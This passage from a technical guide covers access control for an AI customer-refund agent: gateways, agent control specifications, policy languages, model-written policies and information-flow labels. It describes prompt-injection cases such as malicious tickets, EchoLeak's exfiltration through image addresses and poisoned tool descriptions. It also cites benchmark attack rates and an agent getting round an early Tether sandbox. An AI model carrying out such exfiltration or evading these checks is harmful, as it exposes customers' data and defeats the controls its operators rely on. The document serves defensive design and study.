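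Older versions of MCP don't require the check, and the specification advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject requests that use them. A gateway that accepts only the July version will eventually refuse newer clients too. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision, so the shop will need to update this rule.

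Servers now also specify how long others may store their lists of tools, and whether different users may share a stored copy. Gateways can reuse stored lists to reduce traffic, but Körbächer warns that a malicious tool description in a shared copy would reach every agent until the copy expires. The gateway should compare each description with the approved fingerprint before storing it.

Without sessions, a gateway that limits total refunds per ticket has to keep the running total itself, in a store that all its copies can read. Calls to an MCP server on the agent's own machine still never reach the gateway.

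### How the gateway asks for a decision

Once the gateway has a call, it needs a ruling from the decision point. If every product had its own format for this exchange, changing the decision software would mean rewriting every gateway. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardised the exchange. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, published the final version in January. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context:

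```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "issue_refund",
               "properties": {"cents": 8000}},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "99120"},
  "context":  {"ticket": "48213"}
}
```

The answer is true or false, optionally with a reason. If the decision point can't evaluate a request, the answer defaults to false. The standard leaves the rules and the language for writing them to the company.

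The decision point has to rely on the enforcement point to describe the call correctly, which is another reason to put the main check in a gateway. If a hook inside the agent's program supplied the description, anyone who took over that program could report a refund of 80 euros and send one for 200. The decision point should also verify that requests come from the shop's gateway, because an outsider who could send unlimited requests could work out the rules from the responses.

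A yes-or-no answer is awkward when a call needs a manager's approval. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension, lets the decision point mark a refused call as one that somebody could approve. The call stays blocked while it awaits approval. Once it is approved, the decision point can evaluate it again in case something has changed.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

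AuthZEN doesn't specify when an agent's software should ask for a ruling. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, published in June 2026, defines eight moments for doing so. The right-hand column shows a check the shop could run at each one.

| Interception point | Possible check for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| agent_startup | The agent's version matches the register |
| input | The ticket belongs to an existing order |
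| pre_model_call | The prompt contains no card numbers |
| post_model_call | The model has asked only for tools the agent has |
| pre_tool_call | The refund is within the limit |
| post_tool_call | Text from outsiders carries the right label |
| output | The final answer contains no other customer's data |
| agent_shutdown | The ticket's record is complete |

At each interception point, the host (the program running the agent) sends a snapshot of the situation. Under the specification, this becomes a structured input with five parts: the interception point, the item under review (such as a tool's arguments), the full snapshot, any findings from classifiers or other checks, and details of the tool. A policy engine then applies the company's rules to this input.

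The engine returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed with a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to somebody for approval. The version in Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents adds "transform", which replaces the item with an edited copy, such as a message with a card number removed. That version refuses an escalated action if nobody is available to approve it, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*.

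Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that may send email only within its company. A file called a manifest attaches one rule to pre_tool_call and lists send_email as an internal tool. The rule is written in Rego, an established policy language. Suppose the agent tries to write to an outside address:

1. The host holds the call and sends a snapshot containing the tool's name and arguments.
2. The software finds the arguments in the snapshot and adds the details of send_email from the manifest.
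3. The Rego rule checks the recipient, finds that the address is external and denies the call.
4. The host receives "deny" and has to block the email.

The same manifest and snapshot produce the same verdict in a Python program and a Node one, so the company writes the rule once.

The shop would need a different rule, because its customers are all outsiders. The shop could allow email only to the customer who opened the ticket, but then the snapshot must include that customer's address, which the host should get from the shop's records. If the host took the address from the model's text, a malicious ticket might supply both the recipient and the address used to check it. The software also keeps no state between calls, so the host has to include any history the rule needs, such as earlier refunds.

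Microsoft's software is a decision point that returns verdicts to the host, which is the enforcement point. If something goes wrong inside the software, such as an error in a rule, the verdict is "deny". This doesn't cover failures in the host, which might crash, skip a check or ignore the verdict. The software is in public preview, so details may change.

### The other ACS

OWASP's Agent Control Standard is also abbreviated ACS, so a supplier that advertises "ACS support" could mean either one. The shop could use the OWASP standard's list of agent components for its inventory.

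| | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | OWASP's Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | June 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Main purpose | Apply one set of rules across agent frameworks | Let a separate Guardian control agents from different suppliers |
| Where it intervenes | Eight fixed points | Hooks that also cover memory, document retrieval and the creation of sub-agents |
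| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate; "transform" in the toolkit | Allow, deny, modify; also "ask" and "defer" in one contributor's account |
| Also includes | Data labels, findings from classifiers | Trace formats, a live list of components |
| Maturity | Public preview | Version 0.1.0 |

The OWASP standard began outside OWASP, with the security company Zenity among its coordinators. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 1 September that it had received the standard as a donation. The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists three verdicts, but *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for the founding contributor Pillar Security, lists five. Fogel adds that a simple deployment can implement only the small mandatory core.

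The wider range of hooks matters for agents with memory. If an agent saves a customer's false claim to memory, the claim may affect later tickets. The OWASP standard has a hook for memory saves, while Microsoft's specification gives the save its own check only if the agent makes it through a tool.

A Guardian could use Microsoft's software to reach its verdicts. The refund agent has one framework and five tools, so it doesn't need either yet. The shop can write its rules in Rego or Cedar, policy languages that Microsoft's software accepts, and move them later.

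### When the gateway fails

If every call goes through one gateway, all the agents stop when it fails. The shop can reduce this risk by running two copies. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of 88 hours. The July revision of MCP makes running two copies easier, because either can handle any request. But the copies don't always fail independently. A faulty rule installed on both would stop both, so the shop should update them one at a time.

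If the decision point doesn't reply, the gateway can either refuse the call (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The shop handles about 21 tickets an hour, so if the gateway failed open, an hour's outage could cost around 4,200 euros with one maximum refund per ticket. An attacker who noticed the outage could open many more tickets. Worse, anyone able to overload the decision point could switch off the checks at will.

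Failing closed delays refunds, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. The shop should fail closed for every tool that pays money, reads customer records or sends data out. It could still allow read_ticket so the agent can sort tickets for the staff. Staff also need a way to pay urgent refunds by hand. Otherwise, somebody will probably give the agent a direct connection to the payment system during an outage and forget to remove it.

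The more serious objection is that the gateway holds the keys to everything, much as Drift did. Without it, though, each agent would need its own keys, stored closer to text that outsiders control. The shop can limit the damage by giving the gateway short-lived tokens for single actions and keeping its signing key in hardware. It could also use separate gateways for payments and email, though it would then have to maintain both. Even so, an intruder who controlled the payment gateway could request fraudulent refunds with valid tokens. The payment system therefore needs its own limits, which the gateway can't change.

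### A combination for the refund agent

The shop doesn't need equally elaborate checks in all five places. For this agent, a sensible combination would be:

- **Gateway:** the main check on all five tools, using the full message and failing closed as above.
- **Payment system:** a maximum of 200 euros per refund, no more than the customer paid for the order, and a daily total for the agent. It accepts the agent's refunds only from the gateway.
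- **Network:** a firewall that lets the agent's machine reach only the gateway and the model's provider. Web requests from fetch_url leave through a proxy with a list of permitted sites.
- **Operating system:** a restricted environment with no shell and a fixed list of permitted programs and files. An AI arbiter would add cost and uncertainty for little benefit.
- **Framework hook:** optional. It can pass the ticket number to the gateway and catch simple mistakes early, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to stop a payment.

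If the shop can set up only two of these at first, it should choose the gateway and the firewall. Without the firewall, the agent's machine may still be able to send calls that bypass the gateway. If the agent is later given a shell, the shop will have to reconsider the whole arrangement, starting with the operating system.

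## Writing rules for API calls

A gateway can hold a call until the decision point rules on it, but somebody still has to write the rules. Together they amount to one function:

decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The tool and its arguments come from the agent's call. The state is what the shop's systems hold about the ticket, the customer and earlier calls, and the policy contains the limits the shop has set. "Allow" passes the call on, "deny" refuses it, and "ask" holds it for a person to review. The same inputs should always produce the same ruling, because otherwise the shop can't test its rules or explain why a refund went out.

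### The refund agent's policy

The function runs from top to bottom and stops at the first line that produces a ruling.

```
decide(tool, args, state, policy):

  ticket   = state.current_ticket
  customer = ticket.customer

  if tool is read_ticket:
    allow if args.ticket is ticket.id

  if tool is get_customer:
    allow if args.customer is customer.id

  if tool is issue_refund:
    order = state.orders[args.order]
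    deny  if order is missing, or belongs to another customer
    deny  if args.pay_to is not order.original_payment_method
    deny  if args.amount is zero or less
    deny  if args.amount is more than policy.max_refund
    deny  if args.amount is more than order.amount_not_yet_refunded
    deny  if state.refunds_requested[ticket.id] is 1 or more
    ask   if the warehouse has no record of the returned parcel
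    allow

  if tool is send_email:
    allow if args.recipients is exactly [customer.email]

  if tool is fetch_url:
    allow if args.url is in policy.allowed_pages

  deny

policy:
  max_refund    = 200 euros
  allowed_pages = a list of full addresses on the shop's own site
```

The final "deny" is the default. It blocks calls to any tool that somebody adds without writing a rule, and calls to known tools that don't meet the conditions.

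The gateway gets the current ticket from its own records, not from the agent. The email rule checks every recipient, so the agent can't copy in an outsider. The web rule lists full addresses because an agent could otherwise add a customer's data to the end of a permitted address.

The gateway also adds one to refunds_requested as soon as the ruling on a refund is "allow" or "ask", before the payment system replies. Here is how the policy handles three sequences:

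| Sequence | Call | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has returned a parcel and wants her 80 euros back | read_ticket for her ticket | Allow |
| | get_customer for Anna | Allow |
| | issue_refund, 80 euros to the original card | Allow |
| | send_email to Anna's address on record | Allow |
| A ticket contains instructions to send out another customer's record | read_ticket for that ticket | Allow |
| | get_customer for the other customer | Deny: wrong customer |
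| | send_email to an unknown address | Deny: wrong recipient |
| The payment system is slow, so the agent tries again | issue_refund, 80 euros on a 200-euro order | Allow |
| | The same call a minute later | Deny: second refund on the ticket |

Nobody attacked the agent in the last sequence. The order has 120 euros left to refund, so only the count stops the second payment.

### Why judging calls one at a time fails

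A rule that checks only the current call can't stop that second payment, because the two calls are identical. More generally, if every refund of up to 200 euros passes, n refunds can pay out n × 200 euros. No per-call limit can fix this without also blocking ordinary refunds.

Even the policy above has this weakness across tickets. Suppose a customer buys five items for 200 euros each, sends back five empty boxes and opens five tickets. The warehouse scans each parcel when it arrives, so all five refunds pass, and the customer gets 1,000 euros. The shop may have meant to have someone look at any customer who receives more than 400 euros in a month, but no rule expresses that. One maximum refund on every ticket in a day would also pass. The shop needs two more lines just before the final "allow" for refunds:

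```
    ask if refunds to this customer in 30 days + args.amount > 400 euros
    ask if all refunds today + args.amount > 6,000 euros
```

These rules use running totals. Others depend on order, such as allowing a refund only after the warehouse has recorded the parcel.

Totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, under a limit of 5,000 dollars. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three pass because the total is still zero when each request arrives, whereas the third fails if the rule adds up requests. The gateway therefore has to check the total and update it in one indivisible step.

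If the rule counts requests, a failed payment uses up the customer's only refund. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy engine that takes this stricter approach and never restores a used permission. The paper contrasts it with Dyad, an open-source app builder that restores a user's message allowance when a message fails. For refunds, the shop could restore the permission only when the payment system confirms that it paid nothing. After a timeout, nobody knows whether the money went out, so a person should check.

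### Rego, Cedar and Dogwood

A policy language keeps the shop's rules separate from the rest of its software and makes them easier to review than rules written in an ordinary programming language. Of the two established choices, Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is more flexible. It can perform many calculations on the data it receives, such as adding up earlier refunds. Cedar, developed by AWS, is deliberately more limited. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request, and software can analyse a set of these rules for all possible requests instead of a sample of test cases.

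Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, but the gateway can supply a count with each one:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.cents <= 20000 &&
  context.refundsOnTicket == 0
};
```

An analysis of this rule could confirm that it never permits a refund above 200 euros, but not that the gateway counted the earlier refunds correctly.

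Dogwood, which AWS released in the summer of 2026, extends Cedar with rules about earlier events. A rule can require that something happened within a certain period, count how often it happened, or add up amounts. The software works out the answer from the event history and passes it to Cedar, much as the shop's gateway does above. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated analysis is not available for rules about earlier events, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS says the published interpreter is for testing, not production, though its own AgentCore service runs Dogwood rules.

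| | Rego | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| History available to a rule | Whatever the gateway supplies | Whatever the gateway supplies | Recorded events, plus whatever the gateway supplies |
| Main way to check the rules | Test cases | Test cases and automated analysis | Test cases; automated analysis only for rules without history |
| Best suited to | Complicated conditions over varied data | Clear permissions that somebody wants to verify | Rules about order, counts and totals |

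*Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for the AgentCore service, reveals some practical pitfalls in writing rules. The history a rule checks covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. To prevent this, the shop would have to generate the identifier from the ticket number, outside the agent's control. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so it cannot enforce the 30-day limit per customer. The history also includes the current request, so a rule that forbids a refund after any earlier refund request would forbid the first one too.

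Changing a history rule ends all open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. If the shop updated its rules at noon, a ticket that had already received a refund could qualify for another. For money, it's safer to take totals from the payment system's ledger, which rule changes don't erase, so the refund agent could use Cedar with those totals. Dogwood makes more sense for a company with many rules about the order of calls and no convenient record to check.

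### Who should write the rules

People can write the refund agent's rules because its work is narrow. Rules for a general office assistant are much harder to write, because it may summarise email in one task and pay an invoice in the next, and each task needs its own policy. Nobody can write all of these policies by hand, so several research systems have a language model write them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. A model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, such as reading email from one sender. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list.

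The new list is risky because the model may have read an attacker's text before writing it. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a proposal takes effect automatically only when

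A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Lowering a refund limit from 80 to 50 euros passes this test. Replacing order 99120 with order 99121 fails it and needs approval, even though the number of permitted refunds stays the same. An attacker may still fool the model, but can't widen the policy unless a person or system approves the change.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. Shi and colleagues obtained this result with software that automatically approved every policy expansion. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy never changed, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions.

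Progent did less well in later tests. *Trident* (2026) introduced ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which the agent nearly always has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. For example, a user asks the agent to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests. When every update was approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. Careful reviewers wouldn't have caught all of these, because in 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks, the attack succeeded and no approval request named the attacker's target. Presumably some requests were for a broad rule rather than a particular payment.

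Trident instead finishes the policy before any model involved in writing it can read untrusted text. The policy has three layers. An administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task. A model then uses the user's request to write a ceiling for the task and an initial policy within that ceiling. The model can also select templates, which are rules with a blank that the system fills in later from a trusted record.

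For the caterer's invoice, the template allows one payment of up to 5,000 dollars to an account from the company's vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but it can't supply the account number. If the email gives new bank details for the caterer, a payment to that account fails. The amount comes from the email because no trusted record contains it, so only the cap limits it. The shop can set tighter limits because its order system holds both the amount and the original payment method.

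Trident also keeps raw untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's steps. A separate model reads the text and answers questions that each have a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries log₂(n) bits. Administrators set a budget of β bits for these answers and another of σ bits for signals such as whether a call failed. An attacker can then choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This guarantee can be weak, because a combined budget of 24 bits allows almost 17 million. The budgets didn't limit anything in the main tests, where the protection came from the policy, the separation of untrusted text and human approval.

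*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses models for two smaller jobs. Before deployment, one model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and known attacks. A solver searches the draft for cases that violate a list of safety requirements, and people review the result. Once the agent is running, a model fills in fixed fields, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and the rules decide based on those fields. The rules can't change during a task, but the model may still fill in a field wrongly after reading hostile text, and the rules would then give the wrong answer.

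ActGov's rules also transferred badly to new work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0% of tasks when not under attack with rules developed for that benchmark, but only 10.0% with rules developed for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but only because those rules also blocked most of the useful work. A shop that added a new product line or tool would need to revise such rules before relying on them.

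All three systems assume the user's request is trustworthy. This suits an office assistant, but the refund agent's requests come from customers. If the shop had a model write a policy from each ticket, an attacker could dictate the first version. The model would have to work from the shop's instructions and treat the ticket as untrusted data.

For the refund agent, people should write the rules. A model can suggest missing cases or draft test sequences beforehand, if somebody reviews them. During a ticket, a model should at most be able to narrow the rules. For an assistant with varied tasks, a reasonable compromise is to have a model write the policy before it reads anything untrusted, subject to a root policy from the company.

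### What a proof about the engine leaves out

Rules with state are harder to check by testing, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Two recent engines therefore include proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program.

Agenra lets a company declare how often an agent may take an action and where particular values must come from. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. The engine accepts her address only from a designated directory lookup, and marks the permission as used before the email goes out. The proofs show, among other things, that the number of sends stays within the quota and that the recipient's address came from that lookup.

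*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) enforces a policy on agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the system calls. From these it infers what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows every action. It also tracks labels on files. An agent may upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a secret file over the report, Tether blocks the same upload command.

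Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the engine's security records unchanged. They also proved that seven properties of the policy they tested hold for sequences of any length. A comparable result for the shop would be a proof that no sequence of calls can pay out more than 200 euros on one ticket, which no number of tests could establish.

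But a proof covers only the rules somebody wrote. Agenra's first policy for the report required the message to have a "Public" label but didn't specify how the agent should produce it. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their agent trials, this policy admitted five with text from the wrong source. A simpler guard they had written by hand rejected all five. The engine had worked as proved, but the policy lacked a rule. They added one, but the policy still allows the agent to run an outsider's text through the approved tool and send the result.

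A false entry in a trusted source causes a different failure. If someone puts the wrong address for Alice in the directory, Agenra will follow its rules and still send the report to a stranger. The refund agent has the same problem, because customers can edit parts of their own records. An intruder who takes over Anna's account could change her email address and then open a ticket. The policy would allow the agent to send her data to the new address, since that is now the address on record. The shop could add a rule that requires a person's approval when an address has changed in the past two weeks.

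The software around the proved part can also fail. In Agenra, ordinary Python code translates the policy and invokes the tools, so an error there could make it check one call and run another. Tether depends on its record of system calls. When its developers had an agent try to get round an early version, 40% of the attempts succeeded, partly because the software mishandled hard links (second names for the same file). The proofs about the policy engine hadn't revealed these gaps. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded in a small test.

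A company can also enforce rules without proofs. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that separates the actions an agent proposes from those the host application authorises, with permission modes, confirmation requests and a record of events. The paper states that the software gives no formal safety guarantees. For a policy as short as the refund agent's, careful tests and an independent limit in the payment system may well be more useful than a proof.

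### Results from five different settings

The tests of these systems used different tasks, models and attacks, so the rows below don't show which system is best.

| System | Test setting | Task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o; every policy expansion approved | About the same as with no defence | 1.0%, against 39.9% with no defence |
| ActGov | Held-out half of AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro | 51.1% under attack, against 72.9% with no defence | 0.7%, against 8.6% |
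| Trident | ReplanInject with GPT-4.1; every approval request granted | 54.2% under attack, against 20.2% | 4.1%, against 68.1% |
| Agenra | One report-delivery task with a Qwen model; 20 runs under fixed attacks | 5 of 20, the same as with no guard | 0 of 20, against 15 of 20 |
| Tether | Recorded runs of coding and system-administration agents | Not measured; it blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs | 0 of 344 attacks within its scope |

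Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which the software could observe and interpret every action. More than a fifth of the runs in each benchmark involved judgements about content that no file-access rule could settle, such as whether a permitted code change was malicious. Sistla and colleagues also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so an unfamiliar workload might produce more false alarms or missed attacks.

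Agenra's trial was very small, and the hand-written guard also stopped all 20 attacks. Its engine's main benefit may be checking policy changes. ActGov's agents resisted most attacks even without a defence, which left little room for improvement. Its 0.7% attack success rate means that two of 280 attacks succeeded.

Two of the teams ran Progent in their own settings, which allows some fair comparisons. On AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro, Zhang and colleagues found that Progent completed 24.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 51.1% for ActGov. On AgentDojo the order reversed, with 79.9% for Progent and 71.3% for ActGov. *Trident* reports completion rates of 35.4% for Progent and 54.2% for its own system on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, and 64.0% for both on AgentDojo. Progent seems to do well when the request already determines most of the work, and worse when the agent has to discover its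 task along the way. However, both teams were comparing Progent with a system they had developed themselves.

Trident offers extra protection, but with GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject it cost 3.8 times as much per run as Progent. It also issued about one approval request per attacked run. When a simulated reviewer refused every request that named the attacker's target, no attack in this test succeeded.

### Conflicts and new versions

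Rules written by different people will eventually conflict. Suppose the marketing department adds a rule that allows refunds of up to 250 euros for loyal customers, while the general limit is still 200. The simplest approach is to apply the strictest ruling, so that "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". Cedar, Dogwood and Progent give prohibitions priority over permissions. Marketing's rule would then have no effect on refunds above 200 euros, so a test should flag it before somebody promises a customer a larger refund.

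The rules also need to specify which layer takes priority. In Progent, a company-wide prohibition overrides the policy for a single task. The shop could likewise let its finance department set limits that customer support can tighten but not relax.

Every change to the rules should produce a new numbered version with an author and a second person's approval, and the record of each call should include the version number. Before each release, the shop can run its test sequences and then replay the past month's roughly 300,000 calls through the old and new versions to find the calls on which the two disagree.

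A change that only adds permissions can still break legitimate work. Suppose the shop allows two refunds per ticket, one for the delivery charge and one for the item, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the delivery permission to cover items too. If the agent refunds the item first, it uses up the widened permission, and the later refund of the delivery charge fails. The change also lets the agent refund the item twice.

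Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for this problem. They wrote 51 policy changes, of which 21 preserved all the existing sequences of work and 30 didn't. The check approved all 21 and none of the 30, typically in about a tenth of a second. They chose the changes themselves, so nobody knows how well the check would handle a company's real revisions. Approval also doesn't mean a change is safe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

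### Trial runs and exceptions

Replaying old calls can't show how the agent will react to a refusal or whether new kinds of tickets will cause trouble, so a new rule can run for a while without blocking anything. In this mode, which AWS calls LOG_ONLY, the service evaluates the rule and records the decision but doesn't enforce it. The old rules have to stay in force during the trial.

Two weeks would cover about 7,000 of the shop's tickets. If the new rule wrongly flagged none of them, the true error rate would probably be below 3 in 7,000, or roughly one wrongly flagged ticket every five days. That estimate assumes that later tickets resemble those in the trial, so a trial in two quiet weeks of February would be a poor guide to the error rate during the Christmas rush. A trial also measures mainly false alarms, because it may not include any attacks. If a rule uses a total, refunds that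 it would have blocked still go out during the trial and count towards that total, so its later rulings may differ from those under enforcement.

Even a good policy needs exceptions, and temporary ones tend to become permanent. Perhaps a heater costing 280 euros turns out to be faulty, and the shop raises the refund limit for a month. If nobody lowers it again, the agent keeps the extra authority long after the last heater has come back. An exception should therefore contain its own end date:

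```
exception 14:
  change:       max_refund is 300 euros instead of 200
  only for:     orders of the faulty heater
  approved by:  head of customer support
  expires:      31 January 2027
```

The decision function automatically ignores the exception after that date. The payment system has its own 200-euro limit, so it needs the same exception with the same end date.

Trident is stricter still. When a user approves a call that the task's rules don't cover, the approval allows that exact call only once. If the user asks for a wider change, the change lasts only until the task ends. Neither kind of exception can exceed the root policy. The shop could treat unusual refunds the same way and reserve exceptions with an expiry date for cases that affect many customers. If staff keep renewing one of these exceptions, the ordinary rule is probably wrong and should change in the next version.

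## Keeping sensitive data from reaching the wrong place

The refund agent's policy controls where an email goes, but not what it contains. This hardly matters as long as the agent can email only the customer who opened the ticket. But the shop might also let the agent email its courier about missing parcels. The agent may then read Anna's customer record and email the courier, so no access rule stops it from sending the courier the whole record, including everything she has ever bought. With the original send_email tool, it could also send the record to a stranger.

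Each permission is harmless on its own, so the control has to follow the data from one call to the next.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. An outsider could email instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put confidential text from other files into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then fetch the image, sending the text to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot had permission to read both the email and the files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

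The text left through Copilot's answer, so a gateway that checked only tool calls would have missed it. The shop should treat any screen that displays the agent's text as an outbound channel, or block external images on that screen.

### Four ways to protect a value

**Pattern matching** searches text for strings formatted like sensitive data, such as card numbers. Data loss prevention (DLP) software applies it to outgoing messages and files, usually along with lists of known values and fingerprints of known documents, and blocks or holds anything that matches. It requires no changes to the agent, so it is easy to add as a first layer, but it makes the same errors as the scanners that classify stored data.

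**Masking** blanks out a value before the model receives it, so that a card number becomes "card ending 4417". The model can't leak data it never received, but it can't use that data either, so an agent given a masked address can't tell Anna which street her parcel went to.

**Tokenisation** gives the model a stand-in for a sensitive value, and the gateway inserts the real value when it makes a permitted call. For example, if the model generates a call to email "email-3C9", the gateway replaces the stand-in with Anna's email address. Like a credential broker, the gateway has to check the destination first, or it might insert Anna's home address in a message to a stranger. The shop can supply a few harmless facts with each stand-in, such as the country, so that the model can still select the right returns form.

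**Information flow control** attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything derived from it. The model may read the real value, but the labels limit where its output can go.

Each method copes differently when the agent rewords a secret, encodes it or reveals it indirectly:

| | Paraphrase | Encoding | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching and DLP | Mostly miss it | Miss it unless the software can decode that format | Miss it |
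| Masking | Protects the masked value, but free text may describe it in other words | Leaves nothing to encode | Other fields may reveal the masked one |
| Tokenisation | Same as masking | The model can encode only the stand-in | Repeated stand-ins show which records belong together |
| Information flow control | The label stays on the new wording | The label stays on the encoded text | Labels cover what the agent writes, but not what outsiders infer from its actions |

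Suppose Anna's ticket mentions a knee operation. A DLP rule that looks for "operation" won't catch an email saying that she is still recovering from the surgeon's work on her leg. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a stronger content check, in which a separate language model receives the outgoing message and every protected record the agent has read, and answers only "safe" or "blocked". Because the checker can compare the message with the records, it can catch paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the message alone would miss. As a language model, it can still be wrong.

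Unlike labels, masking and tokenisation can also keep a value from the company that runs the model. They work best on structured fields such as addresses and card numbers. The shop needs labels for free text.

### Labels and how to combine them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels with two parts. The secrecy part lists the people who may read the data. The integrity part marks the data as "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced it.

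The labels form a lattice, meaning that they are ordered from less to more restrictive and that any two have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label at least as strict as both. In a simple lattice, data is either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted, which gives four labels. Combining public, untrusted data with secret, trusted data gives secret, untrusted data.

With sets of readers, the rule for combining two labels is:

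(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, t₁ ⊔ t₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers, and ∩ keeps only the readers in both sets. The result is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ are both "trusted". A model's output gets the combined label of everything it has read, on the same cautious assumption as in the reach map.

Two checks then use the labels. A call that sends data passes only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. A call with serious consequences, such as a refund, passes only if everything that influenced it is trusted.

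In the following example, Anna opens a ticket about a missing parcel and pastes in a message from a fake "claims office". The message asks the shop to send her details to an unfamiliar address. The courier may read tickets about missing parcels, but not customer records. The last column gives the label on the agent's context, which is all the text its model has received so far.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the context afterwards |
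|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop's instructions load | Anyone; trusted | Anyone; trusted |
| 2. fetch_url returns the shop's delivery policy | Anyone; trusted | Anyone; trusted |
| 3. read_ticket returns Anna's message | Shop, Anna, courier; untrusted | Shop, Anna, courier; untrusted |
| 4. get_customer returns Anna's record | Shop, Anna; untrusted, since Anna can edit parts of it | Shop, Anna; untrusted |
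| 5. The model writes a summary | Shop, Anna; untrusted | Shop, Anna; untrusted |
| 6. send_email tries to send the summary to the "claims office" | **Blocked:** the recipient is not a permitted reader | Unchanged |

The check in step 6 uses a label that depends on what the agent had read, so it works without detecting the fake message. It would give the same result if the agent had translated the summary or turned every letter into a number. An email to Anna would pass, while an email to the courier would have passed after step 3 but not after step 4.

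### When everything ends up restricted

The labels have stopped the leak, but the agent can now do very little for Anna. It can't email the courier a tracking number that the courier issued, because the context now includes data the courier may not read. It also can't pay a refund to Anna or anyone else, because every ticket comes from outside and is therefore untrusted.

This problem is called over-tainting, or label creep. It worsens as a task goes on because the combining rule can only make labels stricter. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a label blocks a release, no further reading can unblock it.

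Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat, because each agent has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with thousands of made-up tasks and no real language models, and measured the share of tool calls that carried or introduced a secret label. Labels spread less when agents could contact one another directly, because messages no longer passed through agents that didn't need them. With five agents and four secret calls in a 20-call task, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout.

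Direct contact makes monitoring harder as the number of agents grows. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links to monitor, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the secret tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. But even the ideal layout left many calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to relax labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits a specified release of secret data. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Earlier research, which *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises, sorts release rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. The refund agent needs one exception of each kind:

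| | Declassification: asking the courier about a parcel | Endorsement: paying a refund |
|---|---|---|
| What | The tracking number and delivery address | The order number in the ticket |
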